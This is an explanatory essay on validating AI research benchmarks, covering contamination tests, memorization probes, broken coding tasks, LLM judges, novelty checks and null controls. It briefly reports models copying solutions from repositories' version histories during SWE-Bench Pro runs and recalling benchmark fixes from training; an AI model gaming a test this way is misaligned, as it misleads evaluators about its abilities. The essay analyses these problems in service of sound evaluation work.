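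To analyze contamination, the builders rated each task's difficulty by how many steps the study needed, how carefully it had to control for other causes, and how complex the analysis was. They then compared scores within each difficulty level. The table gives the average F1, with the number of tasks in brackets. The training cutoffs are June 2024 for o4-mini and September 2024 for GPT-5.

| Difficulty | o4-mini, before cutoff | o4-mini, after cutoff | GPT-5, before cutoff | GPT-5, after cutoff |
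|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

Differences in task difficulty account for about half of GPT-5's score drop from the earlier tasks to the later ones, which might otherwise be attributed entirely to contamination. GPT-5 averages about 44 on the earlier tasks and 30 on the later ones, but a third of the earlier tasks are easy, compared with one in twelve of the later ones. Weighting each difficulty level by its share of all 30 tasks reduces the gap from 15 points to about 7.

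The rest of GPT-5's gap comes from the medium tasks, where the difference is 21 points with a standard error of about 11. When the builders added ten tasks from computer vision and neural network analysis, the difference on medium tasks fell to 7 points. Samples this small could easily miss a substantial effect. *FIRE-Bench* says the analysis suggests there is no strong contamination signal but doesn't prove there is none. The analysis also leaves out Claude Code and Codex, which had the highest scores.

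The split also depends on how a tester dates the papers. Three of the core papers appeared at a conference in July 2024, just after o4-mini's cutoff, so a tester who used the conference date could wrongly count them as unseen.

Requiring an agent to write and run code only partly prevents it from relying on memory, because the score depends on the conclusion. An agent that runs a poor experiment could still report the finding it remembers. That evidently didn't happen in the logged run on racial bias, where the agent reported its own results, which contradicted the published study.

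### Comparing two models

Sorting tasks by difficulty requires someone to judge the difficulty. If model A's training cutoff falls between two periods, a tester can avoid this judgment by also using model B, whose cutoff falls before both.

| | Earlier tasks | Later tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62% | 40% | 22 points |
| Model B | 35% | 30% | 5 points |

B had no exposure to either set, so its 5-point drop is an estimate of how much harder the later tasks are. Subtracting it from A's drop gives the estimated effect of exposure:

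(62 − 40) − (35 − 30) = 17 points

Without exposure, A would have scored about 45% on the earlier tasks. Economists call this calculation difference in differences and often use it to estimate the effect of a policy that only some places adopted.

The calculation assumes that A learned nothing from the later period and B learned nothing from either period. If A's training data runs past its stated cutoff, the estimate will be too low. Both models also have to attempt the same tasks with the same tools and budget. The most doubtful assumption is that, without exposure, A's score would have dropped by as many points as B's on the later tasks.

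This can easily fail when A is much the stronger model. Imagine that exposure had no effect at all, and that the two periods contained these mixes of tasks:

| | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Both models can solve | 35% | 30% |
| Only A can solve | 27% | 10% |
| Neither can solve | 38% | 60% |

A would score 62% and 40%, and B would score 35% and 30%. These are the scores in the first table, but the true effect of exposure is zero instead of 17 points. The later period has far fewer tasks of medium difficulty, and B's scores don't reflect this because B fails those tasks in both periods. The 17-point estimate can also be too low. If an unexposed A would have scored 40% in both periods, the true effect is 22 points.

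The best protection is a B nearly as capable as A. If none exists, the tester can run several older models of different strengths. If the drop from the earlier to the later tasks grows with ability among models that had no exposure to either set, it would probably be larger still for A.

A third set of tasks, from an even later period, provides another check on the 17-point result. Neither model could have learned from tasks in the second or third period, so the same calculation on those two periods should give a result near zero. A result of 10 points would mean that difficulty affects the two models differently and the 17-point result is unreliable.

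The 17-point estimate is also subject to chance. With 20 independent tasks in each period, its standard error would be about 12 points if A solved every task that B solved, and about 21 if their successes were unrelated. Most research tests have too few tasks for this method to detect anything but a very large effect.

### When the question format decides the result

The form of the questions can also determine whether scores drop after the cutoff. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) wrote two kinds of question from the same mathematics and physics preprints, dated May 2023 to June 2025.

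For the first kind, o4-mini turned theorems into 1,643 questions that each take several steps of reasoning and have one definite answer. Eight models with different cutoffs answered them. If the models had benefited from reading the papers, their accuracy should have fallen after their cutoffs. Instead, it rose by an average of 2.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.8).

The other questions asked models to fill in missing terms in the papers' abstracts. Scores on these did drop, but only slightly. Graded by an automated judge, three models' scores fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points after their training cutoffs. On an older collection of mathematics papers, three other models' scores fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

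Rewording existing questions had a similar effect. Earlier work had found a clear drop after the cutoff on LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems. Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini rewrite 400 of the problems so that the same programs still solved them, and the clear drop disappeared. On questions about dated news events, rewording removed only part of GPT-4o-mini's drop, which shrank from 7.6 points to 5.0.

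To find out why, the team used OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. They chose 40 papers from that data and wrote one question of each kind about each paper. They then estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the multi-step ones.

Zhang and colleagues warn that a model can be contaminated even if its score doesn't drop. The OLMo 2 experiment supports this, because all of those papers were in the training data. Even so, exposure may not have raised the score much, since having read an abstract may not help much with a question that needs a derivation. A drop on fill-in questions shows that a model has seen the papers, but it doesn't show that the model's score on research tasks is too high.

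Zhang and colleagues suggest that the drop may also be missing because recent preprints include more trivial results, which would make the later questions easier and could hide an effect of memory. A tester should therefore run the before-and-after comparison on the research tasks themselves, in the wording the system will get, and still check for changes in difficulty.

### A holdout that tested the wrong thing

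A before-and-after comparison is reliable only if its dates and inputs are. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, examined both problems in forecasts about cancer drug trials. Four language models received the registry records of 675 large, late-stage trials and estimated the chance that each had been completed. The measure of skill is the AUC, the chance that a forecaster gives a completed trial a higher estimate than a stopped one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.923.

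A common way to check for memory is to group the trials by when their results appeared and see whether skill holds up in the newest group. A simple statistical model, which stores nothing about individual trials, shows whether the newest group is harder. Every forecaster did worse on the newest group, but the simple model's score fell the most, from 0.789 to 0.550. The newest trials therefore seemed harder to predict, and the language models seemed to pass the check.

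The dates were unsuitable for this purpose because all 675 trials had finished collecting their main data by 16 December 2025, before Claude's training cutoff of June 2026. Claude could therefore have learned from even the newest group.

The simple model was also a bad control, because one of its inputs revealed the outcome. When a trial stops early, the registry replaces the planned number of patients with the number actually enrolled. The planned number has no predictive value (0.455), but the ratio of actual to planned enrollment reaches 0.755 by itself. Without the enrollment figure, the simple model's score drops from 0.716 to 0.556. The model did worse on the newest group largely because the enrollment figure no longer revealed which trials had stopped, and difficulty had little to do with it. Stopped trials in that group had run longer and enrolled more patients, a median of 358 compared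 with 63 in the oldest group.

Builders of research tasks can make the same mistake. For the task based on paper B, they might supply a table of river levels that someone corrected after B came out. The table would look like ordinary input from 2019 but contain later knowledge. Fezzi caught the enrollment problem by comparing each field with the registry's saved earlier versions, and builders can likewise compare their code and data with dated copies.

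A stricter test removed enrollment and used 136 trials whose outcomes became final after GPT-5.5's cutoff of 1 December 2025. GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.844 to 0.647, and Claude's fell from 0.899 to 0.722. The scores may have fallen because the models could no longer rely on memory, or because these trials were harder.

To separate these explanations, Fezzi compared Claude with GPT-5.5. Claude, but not GPT-5.5, could have learned the outcomes of 93 of the trials. The other 43 became final after both models' cutoffs. If memory gave Claude an advantage, its lead over GPT-5.5 should have been larger on the 93. The lead was instead 0.010 on the 93 and 0.237 on the 43, so the estimated effect of exposure is −0.227 (95% confidence interval −0.447 to −0.042).

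Fezzi reasonably reads this as evidence that remembered outcomes don't explain Claude's lead. But exposure is unlikely to have hurt Claude that much, so something else probably moved the lead, such as chance or a different mix of trials. Only nine of the 43 trials had stopped early. An equal error in the other direction would have looked like strong evidence of contamination.

### Asking models what they remember

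A more direct method is to check whether a model can produce details it could only have learned in training. Fezzi removed the titles and registry numbers from the trial records and asked each model to identify the trial. Claude gave the exact eight-digit registry number for 69% of the trials and GPT-5.5 for 63%. The number can't be guessed from a trial's design. The models' self-reports were useless because every model reported recognizing at least 89% of the trials.

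OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a longer form of questioning. In each task in this benchmark, a model must fix a bug in public software, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's identifier, description, tests and human-written fix, and let it question three other models for up to 15 turns. A judge rated how much task-specific information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its questions.

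GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Gemini needed only a task's identifier to give details of the description and the fix, including the correct line numbers.

Some of the other evidence is harder to interpret. In one case, the prompt already said that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, so a competent programmer could guess most of the fix. GPT-5.2 also added a check for a missing password, which is better evidence of memory because that check is in the real fix but not in the prompt. Running the same test on tasks from after the models' training cutoffs would show how often a good guess is mistaken for memory.

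Badly written tasks provided evidence that recall of training data had raised scores. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, such as tests for features that the task description never mentions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these required an `edit_only` parameter that the description left out. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

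OpenAI switched to another benchmark for its own reports, SWE-bench Pro. The same interrogation found fewer and milder cases of contamination on SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

### Reproducing whole test sets

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) tested four base models with a probe that doesn't reveal any part of the target item. Base models are trained to continue text but not yet to answer users. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question. After answering, it kept generating text, and the team counted how many other test items appeared in the output. An item counted only if the full question, any options and the reference answer all matched.

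Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. One of ERNIE's outputs repeated a misspelling from the original test, "examble", which is very hard to explain without exposure to the test during training.

Matches can be misleading on some benchmarks. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can often write the other. All four models matched between 12.6% and 14.4% of the benchmark, but Qin and colleagues don't count these matches as evidence of leakage. They also point out that finding no matches doesn't establish that the training data was clean, since a model may have learned an item without writing it out in full.

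To measure the effect on scores, one study marked every reproduced item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place among the four models to last. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points.

This adjustment almost certainly exaggerates the effect of the matches it finds. ERNIE scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before the adjustment and 17% after it. ERNIE had reproduced 80% of the items, so the 17% comes entirely from correct answers to the other 20%. It answered about 86% of those correctly, compared with 92% of the items it had reproduced. On OpenBookQA, the corresponding figures are 97% and 99%.

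Such small differences could mean that ERNIE can solve most of the problems without remembering them, or that it also trained on the items it didn't reproduce. The probe can't distinguish between these explanations, so it gives strong evidence of exposure but only a rough idea of how many points the exposure added.

The cancer trials show a similar pattern. With enrollment removed, Claude's AUC was 0.919 on the trials it could identify and 0.849 on the rest. DeepSeek's model did equally well on both groups, even though it identified nearly half of the trials. Claude's higher score on the trials it identified could come from memory, but well-known trials may also be easier to predict.

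### Memory of the title, the method and the result

In a test of research proposals, *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the titles of ten recent papers and asked them to describe the contents. None of the 50 answers showed any knowledge of the papers. The team acknowledges that this rules out only obvious memory of titles, because a model could still have learned a method or a paraphrase of it.

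The difference matters because a research idea spreads beyond the paper it came from. A model might learn the snow term from a textbook or someone's code without learning to associate it with paper B's title. It would fail a title probe but still have the answer to the task. Another model might reproduce B's title and authors from reference lists without having learned anything about the method. A third might have learned from a review that allowing for snow removes most of the spring error, without having been trained on the equation.

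| What the model remembers | How it could raise a score | How to probe for it |
|---|---|---|
| Title | It does little by itself, but an agent with web access could look up the paper | Give the title and ask for the contents |
| Method | It supplies the idea for a task that rewards a better forecast, as in *RSI-Atlas* | Describe A and its spring failures, and ask for the exact equation and settings that B used |
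| Result | It supplies the conclusion for a task scored on findings, as in *FIRE-Bench*, or tells an agent which approach is worth the effort | Ask how much B reduced the error, or have the model choose the real figure from several altered ones |

The probe should test for the same thing that earns a high score. Method probes are the hardest to interpret because a good model may work out the answer without having seen it. Suggesting snow would not show that the model remembers B, but giving B's melting threshold to two decimal places would be good evidence that it does.

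Probes need positive controls too. Before relying on a negative result for B, the tester can ask the same questions about heavily cited papers that are almost certainly in the model's training data. Asking about papers published after the model's release shows how often the probe wrongly detects memory. The tester should run all of these checks in separate sessions from the scored attempts.

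## Checking that the test measures research progress

A tester who finds no sign that the model recalled the answers still doesn't know that a high score reflects research ability. Correct work may fail the tasks, or the grader may accept empty work. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adapts a procedure from educational testing to this problem. The tester states the conclusion the score should support and the conditions that conclusion depends on, collects evidence for and against each condition, and limits the conclusion to what the evidence supports. For a test of research progress, the tester has five main conditions to check.

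| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Are the tasks sound? | Specialists confirm that correct solutions pass and incomplete ones fail |
| Is the grader right? | Its verdicts on work of known quality, compared with those of several experts |
| Is the result new? | A dated literature search that also finds papers the tester planted |
| Do the controls work? | Empty submissions fail, and known advances pass |
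| Does the score predict research outside the test? | What the same systems later achieve on other problems |

### Finding broken tasks

OpenAI adopted SWE-Bench Pro in place of SWE-bench Verified. In July 2026, it withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. By then, the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

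The audit began with an automated filter that read each task's instructions and tests along with models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could run the code investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgments, counting 200 as broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming an opinion before they saw the automated analysis, and counted 249 as broken. Nobody gave the other 445 tasks this deeper review, so the true number of broken tasks may be higher. Reviewing a random sample of those 445 would show how much the filter misses.

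Most of the faults were of four kinds: tests that require details the instructions never mention, instructions that omit requirements a programmer couldn't reasonably infer, instructions that point toward the wrong behavior, and tests that check so little that an incomplete solution passes.

These faults can raise a score as well as lower it. If the engineers are right, 482 tasks are sound. The best model's 80.3% pass rate means 587 passes, so it passed at least 105 broken tasks. Insufficient tests were the main fault in about 69 tasks, so the model passed at least 36 tasks with poor instructions or overly strict tests. It may have inferred the missing details from nearby code or memorized them in training.

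*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole benchmark, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. It found that some tests require the exact class names the original programmers chose, which favors a model that has memorized the code. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because of run-time contamination, in which some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

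Research-progress tasks can have the same faults. For the task based on paper B, an overly strict test might require a snow term even though another correction forecasts just as well. An insufficient test might check the forecast only on a single mild spring, when even the starting method does well.

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful way to catch such faults before a test begins. The benchmark asks agents to reproduce a key experiment from each of 93 published papers, in fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. For each task, a specialist first reproduces the experiment, then repeats it in a clean copy of the environment to check that it doesn't depend on leftover files. The team also scores successful, partly successful and deliberately invalid attempts to see whether the grader can tell them apart. Two other specialists then review the task. This took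 about ten hours of expert work per task, which is a lot, but much better than finding out after publication that a third of the tasks are broken.

### Checking the grader

The deliberately invalid attempts matter because a result can match the published number for the wrong reason, as when a simulation uses the wrong physical model. The grader in *PaperBenchX* therefore ignores the agent's report. It deletes the agent's output files, cuts the network connection, reruns the submitted program and scores only what it regenerates.

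A grader can also rely too heavily on its answer key. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) points out that an evaluator that fixes the target finding in advance can't easily credit a sound claim that the source paper never made. The test then measures recovery of a known result rather than discovery. The sample attempts should include some that are correct but differ from the reference.

Research ideas are harder to grade than programs, and many testers use a language model as the judge. Two recent studies offer encouraging evidence that these judges agree with experts about as closely as experts agree with one another. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas without knowing which system wrote them. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, and GPT-6-Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59. The model did as well as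 the experts on every dimension except soundness, where the experts also agreed least. Liu and colleagues had two experts score 50 proposals. The two experts' scores correlated at 0.56, and the scores of the three best AI judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59.

The comparison by Liu and colleagues makes the judges look slightly better than they are, because an average of two experts contains less random error than one expert's scores. A third expert who agreed with each of the others at 0.56 would correlate with their average at

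0.56 / √((1 + 0.56)/2) = 0.63

so the best judges were probably a little worse than another expert would have been.

A judge can match the experts' level of agreement and still make different kinds of errors. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) warns that a judge may be more consistent than people but rely on misleading cues. Averaging verdicts from more experts can reduce random disagreement, but averaging more verdicts from a biased judge doesn't remove the bias.

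The largest study found much weaker agreement. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints to rate hypotheses that 26 language models had generated from the puzzles in their own papers. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings. They judged each hypothesis on its novelty, its feasibility, its chance of being true and their willingness to pursue it.

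Three AI judges rated the hypotheses on the same scale, and none of their ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any dimension. The scientists gave weak ideas low scores, while the judges rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Two of the judges also rated AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, by 7.30 to 6.20 and 6.67 to 4.36. Bao and colleagues found nothing in the expert ratings to support this preference.

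The studies differ in ways that could explain the gap. Bao and colleagues used older judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, and their raters knew the subject unusually well and knew that the hypotheses came from AI. One study's agreement figure may therefore not apply to another judge, field or set of ideas, so a tester needs to measure agreement again on a sample from the actual test.

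Training a judge on expert ratings helps. Bao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the scientists' preferences, and on new pairs in biology it picked the idea that the scientist had rated more novel 69% of the time. Conference reviewers agree with one another on 61% of pairs, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the reviewers were judging whole papers. But a judge trained on preferences from 2026 would bring later knowledge into a historical test. For example, it might favor the snow term in a 2019 task because hydrologists now regard it as sensible.

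Even a perfect judge of ideas couldn't tell whether an idea works without testing it. Ding and colleagues cite evidence of a gap between how promising ideas look and how they perform in experiments. If a task lets the system run the experiment, the tester should score the result.

### Judging whether a result is new

A measured improvement may still come from an old method, so the tester also has to check novelty. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models judge novelty, using research ideas from papers submitted to the ICLR conference. Ai2, the research institute behind the study, reports in *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* that 154 of the ideas came from highly rated papers whose reviewers had praised their originality, and another 145 came from rejected papers whose reviewers had disputed it.

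The team also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 154 ideas given only the name of a research area, and assumed that these were less novel than the praised ones. A computer science professor checked 30 pairs without knowing which idea came from a human, and chose the human idea every time. The best AI judge had failed to choose the human idea in 25 of those pairs.

Six AI judges then compared pairs of ideas under different prompts. Under one prompt, they had to identify which idea conference reviewers had found novel and which they had not. Under another, they had to pick the novel idea, with no mention of reviewers. With that small change, GPT-5.4's accuracy on pairs that included a generated idea fell by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. Ties counted as wrong, so some of the drop may come from more ties. But the instability doesn't depend on the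 assumption about generated ideas, because two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

The choice of prompt can decide which research system looks better. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from a stronger and a weaker model of the same family, changing only the prompt moved the stronger model's win rate by up to 29 percentage points. Many papers that report novelty gains use a single judge and a single prompt. A tester who uses only one judge should at least repeat the comparison with several reasonable prompts and publish the range of results.

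Giving the judge related papers helped only some models. In one case, a judge correctly rated a combination of two concepts as novel, but after reading one paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a combination of existing parts. A newer judge with unlimited literature search scored 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 working with five supplied abstracts, and cost ten times as much.

The six main judges had to predate the papers, so none was as recent as GPT-6-Astra. In *InsightPro*, Astra agreed with experts on novelty about as well as the experts agreed with one another. Newer judges may give more stable verdicts, but *InsightPro*'s comparison doesn't test whether Astra's verdicts change with the prompt. Other studies also found that models favor calling work novel. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) found that judges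 consistently rated model-written research questions as highly novel when experts did not. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found that models tend to avoid the verdict "not novel".

A positive control can expose this tendency. Sternlicht and colleagues describe one in which the tester adds the paper under review to the collection of earlier work and checks whether its novelty score drops. For a system that proposes the snow term, the tester would run the novelty check twice, once with literature up to 2019 and once with paper B added. If the check returns "novel" both times, it isn't working.

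### Null and positive controls

A null control is a case that should fail a test because it contains nothing of value. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives an example from physics. Scientists often try to describe a complicated system with a few variables, and one common test of such a description is whether the variables' current values predict their future values. A description that sets every variable to zero passes this test because its prediction of zero is always correct. It passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, and a numerical problem caused the five failures.

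A test of whether the description preserves chosen measurements of the original system rejected the empty description every time. On constructed systems with known answers, the self-prediction test alone accepted 47 of 72 nulls. The two tests together accepted none of the nulls and all 24 genuine descriptions. The genuine descriptions are needed as positive controls because a test that rejected everything would also reject every null.

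Several null controls suit research-progress tasks:

- *The starting method, unchanged.* The tester reruns it with new random seeds. If it sometimes counts as an improvement, the threshold is too low.
- *Tuning only.* *Automating ML for Science* (2026) compares its agents with a baseline that adjusts the existing method's settings. If this does as well as the agents, their success doesn't require a new idea.
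- *No data.* *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites a study in which models reached top scores on questions about chest X-rays without receiving the images.
- *Reversed or shuffled data.* *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) argues that an answer should change when the evidence does, and describes a benchmark that gave full credit to an answer that ignored reversed data.

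In the river example, the tester could shuffle the snow records between years so that they no longer explain the spring errors. If an agent still reports success with a snow term, it isn't relying on its data.

Passing all these controls still isn't enough, as an experiment in the same paper on null controls shows. The experiment used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features, which researchers often label with the word each feature responds to most strongly. The labeling test rejected all 16 null features. Removing 405 accepted features from the models, one at a time, specifically hurt predictions of the labeled word for 45% of them, compared with 0.5% of matched controls. The labels therefore carried real information, but more than half lacked this further support.

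The removal test could have missed real effects, so the experiment included positive controls: directions constructed to influence a given word. In two of the four model settings, these controls didn't behave as expected, so the test's sensitivity there is unknown. In the other two, the test detected 90% of the controls but supported only 40% of the labeled features, so poor sensitivity is unlikely to explain most of the missing support in those settings. A test that switched features on where they are normally inactive supported 65% of them, which suggests that a feature can fail one test and still have the effect its label implies.

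Sixteen nulls is also a small sample. A test that wrongly accepted 17% of such cases would still reject all 16 about one time in 20.

The equivalent of the removal test for a research result is to test a prediction that follows from the agent's explanation. If the snow term works because it accounts for melting, the improvement should be large on mountain rivers in spring and close to zero on rivers that get no snow. A tester can reserve rivers of both kinds for this check. An improvement that is the same everywhere may still be useful, but the agent's explanation for it is probably wrong.

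### Planting a leak

A tester can find out how much exposure a contamination audit misses by deliberately creating some and checking how much of it the audit detects.

Suppose a test has 40 tasks, all from after the training cutoff of a model that the tester can train further. The tester picks 20 tasks at random and trains one copy of the model on the papers those tasks are based on, mixed with ordinary text. The tester trains a second copy on the ordinary text alone. An auditor who doesn't know which tasks the tester picked then probes the first copy.

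If the auditor flags 14 of the 20 leaked tasks and 3 of the others, the audit catches 70% of leaks and has a false alarm rate of 15%. Now suppose the same audit flags 12 of 40 tasks, or 30%, for the system that the tester actually wants to measure. The estimated share of exposed tasks, p, satisfies

0.70p + 0.15(1 − p) = 0.30

which gives 27%, or about 11 tasks. If the audit had flagged only six tasks, false alarms alone could account for them.

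The difference between the two copies' scores on the 20 leaked tasks directly estimates how much the leak inflates scores, with no assumption about which tasks are harder. The tester can then check whether an indirect method, such as the before-and-after comparison, gives roughly the same figure.

The planted leak should resemble the kind the tester is worried about. An audit that catches a verbatim copy of the task may miss a paraphrase. The usual filters missed reworded test items in an experiment that Angulo and colleagues cite. For tasks built from papers, the tester might train separate copies of the model on the full paper, a textbook summary and someone's reimplementation of the method. Varying how often the leaked text appears also helps. A short burst of extra training probably leaves a stronger trace than a paper that appeared once among trillions of words of training data, so the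 measured detection rate is likely too high. If the tester can't train the model under test, its developer would have to run the check.

### What one kind of research says about another

*PaperBenchX* appeared in October 2026, a month after an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. Yet the same model fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 papers (13.98%) in *PaperBenchX*, which was the best result of the ten agents tested.

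量子位's *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, attributes the contrast between AI's results in mathematics and in reproducing papers to how easily each kind of work can be checked. Lean can verify a proof, but no equivalent exists for a simulated antenna, where a plausible number may come from a simulation that hadn't converged. Wu and colleagues' scores fit this explanation. GPT-6-Astra earned 73% of the credit for building models and 69% for running them, but 53% for showing that the results supported the paper's claim. Across all agents, 304 attempts earned at least 80% for both building and running, but only 53 of those counted as full reproductions.

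But the two sets of results also count different things. A *PaperBenchX* score includes every failure, whereas an announcement about a famous problem usually leaves out the other problems the agents tried. The Navier–Stokes effort ran for 88 hours with many agents, while GPT-6-Astra averaged six hours per paper. An attempt counted as a full reproduction only if it earned more than 90% of the available credit, and GPT-6-Astra earned 59% on average. Having specialists attempt some of the tasks under the same conditions would show how demanding that threshold is.

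Reproducing a paper isn't the same as advancing a field. An agent could be poor at operating antenna software but good at inventing machine learning methods. Even within *PaperBenchX*, average credit ranged from 34% on radio-frequency filters to 84% on computational materials science, so the overall score would poorly predict performance in either field.

A score may still predict which of two systems will do better in another field. *OpenProblemBench*, the set of unsolved problems in mathematics and physics, tested five of the same models.

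| Model | *PaperBenchX*, average credit | *PaperBenchX*, fully reproduced | *OpenProblemBench*, judged solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 59.1% | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 55.1% | 9.7% | 7.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 49.2% | 7.5% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.8% | 5.4% | 6.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.8% | 7.5% | 5.5% |

Ranking the models by average credit gives almost the same order as ranking them by problems solved, with a rank correlation of 0.9. Two unrelated orderings of five models would agree at least this well about one time in 24. The evidence is modest because four of the models score very close together on *OpenProblemBench* and the AI judges there disagreed with one another. It still suggests that a score can predict how models rank on another test even when it is useless as an estimate of their success rate.

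Test scores may agree with research progress only because both reflect general ability. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of common-sense tests, distinguishes criterion validity from incremental validity. A benchmark has criterion validity if differences in its scores match differences in some outcome outside the benchmark that matters. It has incremental validity if it predicts that outcome better than general measures of ability already do. A research benchmark that only identifies the newest and largest models would have criterion validity but not incremental validity.

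No published study appears to correlate systems' scores on research benchmarks with the research they later produced. The nearest equivalent, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, concerns a different ability. Within a single research benchmark, *Scientist World* (2026) found a correlation of 0.89 between agents' scores and ratings of how well they conducted their research. This is useful internal evidence, but both measures come from the same attempts.

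A proper study would first record many systems' benchmark scores, then give every system the same budget for a set of unsolved problems, and have experts judge the results a year later. Counting the published discoveries that used each system would be easier, but the counts would be hard to interpret. Popular systems get more users, more computing power and better problems, so the number of discoveries might correlate with benchmark scores even if the benchmark measured nothing about research.

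### Reporting what the score depends on

Readers can't do any of these checks if a developer publishes only a model's name and a percentage. Angulo and colleagues propose a disclosure form with four fields. The table shows the form filled in for an invented test on the river papers.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Results for separate groups of tasks | Single steps: 31 of 50. Unaided chains: 2 of 10. Confidence intervals for both |
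| Elicitation budget: the tools and effort the system was allowed | Named agent program and version, 12 hours and one attempt per task |
| Contamination controls, one entry for each of the five types | Direct: controlled. Derivative and temporal: not controlled, because the papers are public. Distributional: unknown, not assessed. Acquired: unknown, because the network was off but nobody monitored the isolation |
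| Regeneration: whether others can produce new tasks of the same kind | Task-building programs published |

"Unknown" is a valid entry, which is sensible because an outside tester often can't find out what a closed model was trained on. The tester should also say whether nobody could know, nobody checked, or the information is confidential.

Angulo and colleagues then checked how much of this evaluators already disclose. They selected 41 documents, including developers' reports on their models and papers that introduce benchmarks, and had two outside coders look for each item. Of the 38 documents that qualified, 39% fully reported results for separate groups and 13% fully reported the elicitation budget, though 92% at least mentioned it. None addressed all five types of contamination.

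The exact percentages are uncertain because the coders often disagreed. Angulo and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the 29 documents in the main comparison, the median kappa across the eight items was 0.21. When one coder later repeated some of the work, the two sets of answers had a kappa of 0.84.

Some of the low values are less bad than they look. On derivative contamination, the coders agreed in 79% of documents, but kappa was 0.00 because both almost always recorded that the document didn't address it. On acquired contamination, they agreed in only 55%, and most disagreements were about whether the item applied to the evaluation. Angulo and colleagues have since written clearer rules for this, but nobody has tested them. Evaluators who fill in the form themselves should find it easier because they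 know what they did, but they still have to decide whether the system could obtain answers during the run.

The form covers contamination but not dependencies. For a research-progress task, the tester should add which earlier results the system received, who chose the problem, what help people gave during the run, and the date of the last literature search. The form also omits the grader, so the tester should report how the grader scored the null and positive controls.
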